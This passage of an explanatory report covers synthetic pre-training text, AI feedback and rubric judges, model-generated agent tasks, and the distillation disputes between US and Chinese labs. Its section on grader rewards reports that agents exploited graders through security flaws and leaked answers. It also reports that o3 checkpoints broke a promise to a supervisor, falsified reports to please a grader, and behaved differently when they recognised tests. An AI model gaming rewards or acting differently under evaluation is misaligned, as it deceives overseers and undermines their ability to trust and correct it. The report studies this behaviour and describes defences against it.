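The clearest disclosure of synthetic text in pre-training comes from the American company Arcee AI. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. Arcee AI trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, sampled proportionally from a 20-trillion-token mixture. If all the synthetic text went into that mixture, it made up about 40 per cent of it.

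Other developers disclose less about how much synthetic text they use. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens. Its developers generated some of the training text from source documents and some from lists of topics. Developers can also use a great deal of synthetic text without generating any themselves. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of a 12.5-trillion-token corpus came from NVIDIA's public collections, which mix web text with model-written text.

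Results from short experiments may not carry over to training on this scale. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a model from the Russian company Yandex, reports that some methods, such as augmenting factual data, helped in shorter training runs but not in longer ones. Most of the controlled studies above trained each model on no more than 200 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the number used for Trinity Large.

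### Synthetic text without a stronger teacher

In all these methods, the generator has already learned from text outside the student's dataset. Yang, Zhang and colleagues removed that advantage. Their method, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, uses one fixed collection of documents and has three steps:

1. A program finds pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a research paper and the code that implements it.
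2. A model already pre-trained on the collection learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first. This model is the synthesizer.
3. The synthesizer writes new documents based on ones drawn at random from the collection, and a new model trains on the real and synthetic documents together.

Ordinary pre-training treats each document separately, so it makes little use of the connections between documents. Yang, Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by assuming that two related documents $d_1$ and $d_2$ share an underlying concept $c$:

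$$P(d_2 \mid d_1) = \int P(d_2 \mid c)\,P(c \mid d_1)\,dc$$

To predict the second document well, the synthesizer has to infer which concept the first is about and then write something new about it. For example, it turned a forum post reviewing coffeehouses in San Diego into an essay about espresso machines and beans. The idea that it infers a concept is only an interpretation, because nobody knows how real documents come about.

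They compared the method with repeating the collection 20 times and with using far more real text. In each case, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same total number of tokens. The table shows average accuracy on the six question-answering benchmarks.

| Real text available | Total training | Repetition only | With synthetic text | With far more real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
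| 50 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |

In the smaller experiment, synthetic text gave 42 per cent of the improvement that more real text would have given, and in the larger one it gave 48 per cent. The comparison model in the larger experiment, however, had only about ten times as much real text, because the full collection held 482 billion tokens. The models are also matched by number of training tokens, which doesn't count the compute used to train the synthesizer and generate its documents.

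The synthesizer also made many mistakes. In the smaller experiment, 15.1 per cent of its documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8 per cent of real ones, and about a quarter were unrelated to the document they were based on. With five times as much real text, the share with factual errors fell to 8.7 per cent and the share of unrelated documents to 7.8 per cent. The student improved despite these errors, so a model can get more out of a fixed body of text by writing about it. But the method adds no new facts, and in both experiments more real text worked better.

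## Using models to label answers, set rewards and build practice tasks

Models also do much of the work of judging answers in preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and of setting the tasks.

### A written constitution in place of raters

The practice began at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without any human labels of harmful answers. People supplied a constitution, consisting of 16 short principles for each of two training stages, and a few worked examples. The procedure runs as follows:

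1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. A program picks a principle at random and has the same model criticise its answer, then rewrite it. This happens four times per prompt.
3. Developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads both alongside a principle, such as preferring what a wise and polite person would say, and gives a probability that each is the better one.
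5. Training then continues as in RLHF, with these comparisons in place of human judgements of harm.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then criticises its own answer, pointing out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and rewrites the answer to advise against it.

The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons, one for each harmful prompt. Bai and colleagues still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the feedback model replaced only part of the human labelling. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new models also almost never gave evasive refusals.

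That comparison somewhat favours the constitution. The crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were harmless, whereas the workers who produced the older human labels had rewarded evasion. But this also points to a practical advantage of AI labels, since changing what they reward takes a few new sentences rather than a new round of human labelling.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

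Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, but a comparison gives only the better of two. The standard preference model connects them:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives A an 82 per cent chance of being preferred. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this, because only the gap matters. If a human rater picked A, the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, and training widens the gap. A feedback model can give a probability instead of a single choice, say 60 per cent for A. Training then narrows the gap towards 0.41, where the formula also gives 60 per cent.

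Bai and colleagues got much better results from the feedback model's probabilities than from all-or-nothing labels. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the student learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent worked best.

### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models with labels from either people or the largest PaLM 2 model. They gave the labelling model each pair of answers once in each order, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. When the order was reversed, the largest model still chose the answer in the same position in 18 per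 cent of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56 per cent.

Human evaluators then judged the students. The first two rows of the table show how often they preferred a student's output to what the same model produced before reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

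The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. Part of the gain in summarisation came from longer summaries, and correcting for length lowers the figures to 61 and 59 per cent. For summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74.2 per cent against 79.3), but the student trained with it did just as well.

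The labelling model did not have to be larger than the student. When the two were the same size, evaluators preferred the trained student's summaries 68 per cent of the time. In a helpfulness test, the same saved model served as both the starting student and the grader. It scored replies directly from 1 to 10, and evaluators preferred the trained version 66 per cent of the time.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67, so 100,000 comparisons would cost $6,000 with AI labels and $67,000 with human ones. These are 2023 prices for judging summaries of Reddit posts, and they exclude training annotators and setting up the labelling model. They are of little use for estimating the price of expert judgement.

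### Judges that score against a rubric

As Lambert describes, developers later extended AI feedback from pairwise labels to judge models, which grade an answer directly, and to rubrics. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often specific to one prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses it to compute a reward, which in simplified form is

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})$$

For prompt $x$ and answer $\hat{y}$, the judge sets $c_j$ to 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and to 0 otherwise. The weights $w_j$ add up to one. If a user describes chest pain, the rubric might give 0.5 for advising an emergency call, 0.3 for asking about current medicines and 0.2 for plain language. An answer that advises the call in plain language but doesn't ask about medicines earns 0.7. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to RLVR.

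Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a single right answer, and they can also improve training where one exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

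The Chinese company Moonshot AI had its model Kimi K2, which has over a trillion parameters, judge its own answers during training. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 compared pairs of its answers to open-ended prompts using general rubrics, rubrics meant to prevent it from exploiting the scoring, and rubrics that people had written for particular cases. Moonshot kept retraining the judge on results from tasks with verifiable outcomes, to keep its subjective judgements tied to that evidence.

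### Inventing tools, users and problems

An agent learns by acting, so it needs tasks to practice on. Each task consists of a problem, an environment with tools and data, and a test of success. Real systems are hard to use as practice environments because they cost money, hold private data and do not reset after a mistake.

For Kimi K2, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more, in fields from financial trading to robot control. It then generated thousands of agents by combining different instructions and sets of tools, and wrote tasks with rubrics for each agent. One model played the user, and a simulator returned the tools' results, including occasional failures. A judge kept only the records of successful attempts, and Moonshot trained K2 on tens of thousands of them. Moonshot reports significant improvements in tool use. For coding,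 it also used real software, because a simulator can incorrectly predict what a program would do.

The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach for a Korean model. Training only on simulated tool use, without dedicated reinforcement learning, gave the model a score of 60 on Tau2-Bench, which tests agents on customer service.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a larger collection, used for reinforcement learning.

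| Type of agent | Tasks | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Models |
| Coding | 24,667 | Real | Existing material |
| Data analysis and calculation | 5,908 | Real | Existing material |
| General | 4,417 | Model-made | Models |

For the general tasks, an agent gathers data on a subject such as travel, stores it in a database and writes tools to query it. It then writes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks the solution, and revises them until the solution passes. It makes the task harder step by step, updating the solution and the check each time. In one resulting task, a traveller wants a three-day itinerary from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and with limits on meals and tickets that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. A few lines of code can check whether a plan meets these conditions, although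 finding one that does takes a long search.

This difference lets a model set problems that it usually fails. DeepSeek tested the model that created the general tasks on 50 of them, and the model solved 12 per cent at the first attempt. The best competitor, GPT-5, solved 62 per cent. DeepSeek then trained an earlier version of V3.2 only on the general tasks, and it improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments it had never seen. A version trained only on search and code did not improve on those benchmarks.

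### Discarding broken, trivial and impossible tasks

Models write many bad tasks, so much of the work lies in removing them. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) sets two conditions:

$$v(Db^0)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad v(\mathrm{Exec}(\pi^*, Db^0))=1$$

The test $v$ has to fail on the untouched database $Db^0$ and pass after the reference solution $\pi^*$ has run on it. The first condition rules out tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, such as cancelling an order that the database already lists as cancelled. The second rules out tasks whose reference solution does not work.

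A task can meet both conditions and still be useless for training. The reference solution's author sees the whole database, but the agent has to find the information through its tools, which may not be able to reach it. DeepSeek therefore kept a general task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. This filter also discards some good tasks, since a model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all 100 about 37 per cent of the time. *CrossEnv* (2026), which builds tasks spanning several applications, requires two successful attempts.

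Tasks that a model writes in one pass tend to be easy, and *AutoGym* (2026) notes that models of the same class can generally solve them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes simulators that agents build from technical documents. The developers keep a task only if a strategy based on the information available to the solver does better than both doing nothing and acting at random. Moonshot chose moderately difficult mathematics and science problems for K2 because very easy and very hard problems provide little signal.

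DeepSeek has since trained a model to build better tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes rewarding the model for the difficulty and correctness of the tasks it builds. For coding tasks, one agent chooses a starting point in a software project and plans the tests, and another sets up the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task. An inspection agent reads their attempts and looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes these problems.

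DeepSeek says it left its training algorithms essentially unchanged and credits better data and environments with "essentially all" of the gains from post-training. The finished model's scores cannot confirm this, because the same release also introduced a new architecture and better pre-training data.

Quantity is no longer the main obstacle. *SynthTools* (2025) offers 79,925 tasks in 6,800 environments, all made by models. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a system that produces about 35,000 candidate tasks a day for agents that operate a computer. In its tests, 94.5 per cent of the generated checking programs ran, and removing the judge model from the pipeline cut that rate by 32.2 per cent. But a program that runs can still check the wrong thing. *Fara-1.5* (2026) instead uses only six detailed environments, including email, a calendar and a marketplace. Its developers argue that shallow environments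 add little, however many attempts agents make in them.

### Learning what the grader rewards

The main weakness of all these methods is that they train the student to score well with a grader, and the score is only a stand-in for what people want. Where the two differ, the student learns whatever scores well. Bai and colleagues already saw this when they trained for too long. Their models became too harsh towards users and added stock reassurances, such as telling people who had asked about racism or terrorism that they were valued.

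Agents have more ways to exploit a grader, and they can pass even an exact test without solving the task if they can find the answers. DeepSeek reports that agents frequently tried to exploit graders during the training of V4.1-Flash, using recently disclosed security flaws and obtaining leaked answers from servers that distribute software packages.

A student may also learn, more generally, to work out what the grader will reward and do that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capability and included no safety training.

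When a grader rewards the behaviour that developers intend, a model that seeks the grader's approval acts the same as one that follows the developers' intentions. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished by any means. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

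| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader in both cases. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over users or leadership grew during training, while the balance between users and leadership changed little. That counts against the explanation that later versions simply absorb documents better. But the growth was clear in only two of the four main tests, and smaller or uncertain in the others.

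These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the documents made the conflict between grader and leadership unusually explicit. The result still matters for any developer who relies on automatic grading, because it suggests that a model's good behaviour can depend on its beliefs about what earns reward. In another experiment, an open OpenAI model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests moved 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred coding style, compared with 33 for the original model.

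### Verifiers, mixed graders and human checks

Developers reply first that they can use verifiers wherever possible, since a proof checker is harder to fool than a judge model. But a verifier checks only what someone has managed to specify, and the agents that DeepSeek caught were attacking the environment in which the test ran. DeepSeek responded by restricting each agent's access to files and networks and by counting a crashed environment as a failure. It also reinspects tasks whenever a new training run uses them, because new attempts can reveal faults that earlier ones did not.

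Developers can also combine graders with different weaknesses. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) uses a program, a judge that reads the record of the attempt, and an agent that inspects the environment before and after it. A false report of success might persuade the judge, but the agent can check whether a file is missing. Moonshot added a separate check for answers that falsely state that an instruction was followed. Combining graders helps less when they miss the same errors, which is likely if they are based on the same model.

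Højmark and colleagues doubt that wider training alone will solve the problem, because a student that predicts its graders correctly gets as much reward as one that shares its developers' aims. The remaining option is for people to check models outside the training loop. Lee and colleagues read a dozen outputs before choosing each final model and had three people judge every test case. They noticed that their trained students often ended summaries with stray punctuation, possibly because the reward model favoured it. Human checks also have limits. Højmark and colleagues show models that recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test, and chose the user because they expected the evaluators to reward that.

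### What companies still buy from experts

AI companies still pay for human labels, even though AI labels are cheap. As of January 2026, they were hiring finance professionals, doctors, lawyers and other specialists through contractors to design tasks, write example solutions, define what should earn reward and sometimes grade answers, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. People still wrote most rubrics, although some start-ups were trying to have models write them. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, the largest of these contractors, had revenue of close to $1 billion a year.

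Companies also bought environments. A working copy of a website cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds, which implies that it spent several million dollars. It can reuse the copies for later models. Coding tasks are easier to produce automatically, but few candidates pass the checks. One public pipeline started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than one in 20.

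Even DeepSeek's automated system draws on people's work. It builds many of its tasks from employees' and outside partners' sessions with the model, and it selects coding sessions that were highly complex or in which the model did badly.

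## Gains in released models, and how much the teacher explains

Commercial models combine most of these methods, and the companies that sell them rarely disclose how much each method contributed. Google has been unusually open about distillation. It releases each generation of its Gemini models in a large version, Pro, and a smaller, faster one, Flash.

### Google's Flash models

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2015 paper on distillation, told the podcast *Latent Space* that for several generations each new Flash model has been as good as the previous Pro model or better. Search Engine Journal, which covered the interview, says Google regularly develops new abilities in its largest models, then distils them into Flash, which is fast and cheap enough to run in Search.

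Oriol Vinyals, another co-author of that paper and now one of Gemini's leaders, gave a similar account at the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026, in a conversation transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. He had not expected the pattern to last this long and thinks it may be accelerating. The method has since become simpler. In the original project, Vinyals and his colleagues trained 50 models on 300 million images, made some of them experts on categories such as cars or wild animals, and distilled them all into one. Google now uses one very good teacher and one student, and otherwise follows the 2015 method with modest changes.

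A Flash model that learns from the new Pro can fall well short of it and still beat the previous Pro. Matching the previous Pro therefore doesn't show that the previous Pro was the teacher.

Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, was cheaper for customers than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It cost $0.50 per million tokens of input and $3 per million of output, according to Kilpatrick's *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 to $2.50 for input and $10 to $12 for output, according to TBPN Digest's *Google's Logan Kilpatrick on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025). Sending 10 million tokens and receiving 2 million would therefore have cost $11 with 3 Flash and between $32.50 and $49 with 2.5 Pro.

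Gemini 3 Flash, the cheaper model, also did better on many benchmarks and ran three times as fast. It scored 90.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond and, without tools, 33.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 78 per cent, beating Gemini 3 Pro at less than a quarter of the cost. TBPN Digest reports that when Google switched a programming tool in AI Studio to 3 Flash, people built more with the tool and were more likely to return to it.

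Price per token is only a rough guide to the cost of a task, because reasoning models generate different numbers of tokens before answering. Kilpatrick reports that 3 Flash on its lowest thinking setting often beats earlier versions on a high setting, so the saving probably holds per task as well. A small model may still recall fewer facts than a large one. Dean told *Latent Space* that storing obscure facts is a poor use of a model's parameters when it can look them up. A gap in factual recall like the one He and colleagues measured matters less in a product with built-in search than in a closed-book test.

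Other companies confirm that they use distillation, but their results are less well documented than those of the small Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1's students. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Meta released the weights of its model Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and highlighted its use of distillation throughout training. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

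### Why the teacher's share is hard to measure

Gemini 3 Flash beat 3 Pro on several benchmarks, including ARC-AGI 2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. According to TBPN Digest, Kilpatrick said this was because Google's researchers had given Flash about a month's worth of post-training improvements that were not ready when 3 Pro shipped. The same improvements might have raised 3 Pro's scores just as much.

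The comparison with 2.5 Pro has this weakness to a greater degree, because a whole generation of changes separates the two models. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who also leads work on Gemini, said in the conversation with Vinyals that current models are not much bigger than those of three or four years ago but can do far more. Better data, architectures and reinforcement learning could all have contributed to that, whether or not the models learned from a teacher.

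Let $S_{\text{Flash}}(\text{new}, \text{teacher})$ be the score of a Flash model trained with the newest methods and a teacher. Google's comparison with the old Pro is

$$S_{\text{Flash}}(\text{new}, \text{teacher}) - S_{\text{Pro}}(\text{old})$$

whereas the teacher's contribution is

$$S_{\text{Flash}}(\text{new}, \text{teacher}) - S_{\text{Flash}}(\text{new}, \text{no teacher})$$

Suppose the old Pro scores 60 and the new Flash scores 70. If Flash would have scored 66 without a teacher, the teacher added 4 points and Flash would have beaten the old Pro anyway. If Flash would have scored 55, the teacher added 15 points, and without it Flash would have scored below the old Pro. A customer comparing the two products sees the same 10-point lead in both cases.

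A clean test of the teacher's effect would train two copies of a small model from the same starting weights, on the same text and with the same post-training, but give only one a teacher. Both would answer the test questions with the same limit on reasoning tokens. Because a teacher uses computation, a third copy should train without one and use the same amount of computation to train on extra text. To compare 3 Flash with 3 Pro fairly, Google would also have to give 3 Pro the extra month of improvements. The controlled test in the Gemma 2 report is close to this design, except that the model without a teacher got no extra text. Qwen3's comparison of on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning started both from the same model, but that model had already learned from a teacher's text.

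Even "no teacher" needs a definition, because the control model might still train on web pages that another model rewrote or on rewards from a judge model. Different kinds of help can also teach the same thing. Removing either the teacher's probabilities or its written solutions might then reduce performance only slightly, because the other remains, while removing both would reduce it a lot. To separate these effects, a developer would need several full training runs, most of which would produce models it has no reason to sell.

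### Counting exchanges with a rival's model

When the teacher belongs to another company, even the amount of its text used for training is in dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers for training in more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

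Later counts are much higher. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The table gives the figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The last column divides each count by the length of its period in days, taking May to July as 92 days.

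| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

An exchange is one request and one reply, so a single coding session with an agent can produce dozens. Not every exchange became an example for a student to imitate. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, and Moonshot kept at least some of these for training. Z.ai used Claude to clean up reasoning traces, grade other models' answers, filter data and write tasks with solutions and tests. In the February cases, DeepSeek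 had used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning, grading answers against rubrics. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering on its training systems.

The totals are still very large by the standards of published post-training datasets. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged only 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 35 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train R1's students. Anthropic attributes each campaign with high confidence, but it competes with the companies it accuses. Only Anthropic can see this traffic, and outsiders cannot check the counts or learn how much of the material survived filtering.

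### Washington, Beijing and the chip makers

The US government adopted a stronger version of the charge in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. They also consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of obtaining this data.

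The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. Ten billion tokens is a lot of post-training data, but it is less than a tenth of a per cent of the 17 trillion on which Arcee AI trained Trinity Large. Distillation on this scale could be central to how a model reasons and uses tools while supplying almost none of its pre-training data. One of the agencies' lists also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek supposedly used for R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, and both of those models came out in the second half of that year. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the company could not have used those two to build the original R1.

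China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations as groundless the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese companies. This defence of distillation does not address the agencies' complaint, because they accept the method as legitimate and object to unauthorised access and the scale of the copying.

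A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. American industry is also divided. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures and leave ordinary distillation alone. The signatories have their own interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models and Hugging Face hosts open ones. The same week, the White House accused Moonshot of copying a model from Anthropic but defended open-weight models, which anyone can download. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that distinguishing copying from open release could allow action against Chinese companies without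 broad limits on open models.

Anthropic argues for action on grounds of safety as well as competition. It says a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It also reports from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. This would be because general reasoning ability carries over from one field to another.

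Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an investigation that AsiaOne published in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is appealing because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it as often as it likes.

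These documents show that the practice is widespread and mostly open, but they contain little evidence of how much it contributed to China's best models. The people Reuters interviewed disagreed on that. A US official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Much of the distillation that Beijing encourages is meant to put small, cheap models into factories rather than to improve China's best models.

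### Copying without the probabilities

One objection to Washington's view is technical. A rival that buys access receives text and no logits, so it might seem to be copying far too inefficiently to catch up. The objection has some mathematics behind it. When a teacher gives a word the probability $p$, an estimate of $p$ from $n$ samples has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Without the teacher's probabilities, a student would need about 1,000 samples of the same position to estimate the teacher's 12 per cent probability for "sofa" to within one percentage point. On-policy distillation, which saves a lot of computation, also requires these probabilities.

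But a student rarely needs those proportions to reason well. He and colleagues found that teachers are very confident in worked calculations. When a teacher gives one token a 99 per cent probability, a single sample will almost always show that token, so the logits would add little. The student then needs text that contains a good method, and R1's students learned one from text alone. Grades and rubric scores don't require logits either, so a rival can use a closed model as a judge almost as easily as its owner can.

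The claim that such copying is too inefficient to matter is therefore wrong, at least for reasoning. But this does not show that copying explains the Chinese models. R1's students were trained on complete reasoning traces, whereas Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. Anthropic says that several laboratories obtained fuller traces anyway. It also reports "significant uplift" from distillation in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but does not give the size of the uplift or the number of exchanges. Those figures would do more to settle the argument than another count of the campaigns' exchanges.

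R1's students were also much smaller than their teacher and started from good base models. Moonshot had to pre-train the far larger Kimi K2 before it could use any teacher's answers to refine it. Even Anthropic, which believes that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, says that distilling at this scale takes advanced chips.

Some of the best Chinese methods cannot be carried out through a text interface. DeepSeek and Xiaomi needed their specialist models' output probabilities to merge the specialists into one model, so both companies must have held those teachers' weights. The specialists themselves may still have trained on some of Claude's text. A model can have a long chain of teachers, and an outsider who tests the finished model cannot reliably separate their contributions.

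### How far behind open models are

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so people on both sides of the dispute cite how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model reaching it. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model.

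Other methods give somewhat different estimates. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap averaged about four months as of September. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity alone at six to seven months. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them.

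A lag in months can stand for a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast the leaders are improving. If the length of task that the best closed models can handle doubles every $d$ months, a lag of $L$ months corresponds to a ratio of

$$2^{L/d}$$

Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lead of 4.4 months over open models means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to 2.2 months, closed models with the same lead could handle tasks four times as long. Mozilla finds that open models have been improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. At the current rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the trend rests on few models and may not hold that long.

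*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring every generation of models with the same tests, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. All good models score near the maximum on an old test, so the gap between them seems to vanish. On a very new test, all but the leading models may fail to score at all.

These figures can't show what causes the gap. A company that trains on a rival's answers would come out some months behind, because it has to wait for the rival's release, collect the answers, train and test. But a company could fall just as far behind while working independently, if it had fewer chips but read the leaders' papers and hired good researchers. China has plenty of such researchers. To Vima describes a network of them, many from Tsinghua University, who publish openly and share ideas across companies. Release dates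 also make the gap harder to measure, because a company may use a closed model internally for months before outsiders can compare it with an open one.

Differences in the lag between skills might be more informative. If copying drives Chinese progress, the lag should be shortest in the skills that companies copied most and longest where closed models refuse to help. According to Anthropic, the most copied skills are coding, tool use and reasoning. The longer lag in cybersecurity fits this prediction, since Anthropic restricts what its strongest public model, Claude Fable, will do there. But it fits other explanations equally well, such as a lack of interest in cybersecurity among open developers.

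The most direct test would be to stop the copying and see whether the lag grows. American companies are now trying to stop it, but AsiaOne reports that the US government also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

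## How a student can pass its teacher

A student can outperform its teacher if its training contains information that the teacher's ordinary answers lack. Developers can add such information by letting a teacher try many times and discarding its failures, by combining several teachers, or by using a weak teacher to bring out something the student already knows. Pure imitation leaves little room for a student to pass its teacher. The KL divergence between the two is lowest when they are identical, so a student that does better than its teacher scores worse on that measure than an exact copy would.

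### Many tries and a check

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. The probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a problem on 20 per cent of attempts will solve it at least once in 16 attempts 97 per cent of the time. A verifier adds the information about which answer is right, which makes the model a much better teacher than it is on a single attempt. A student trained on the selected answers, whether a different model or the same one, may learn to do on the first try what used to take 16.

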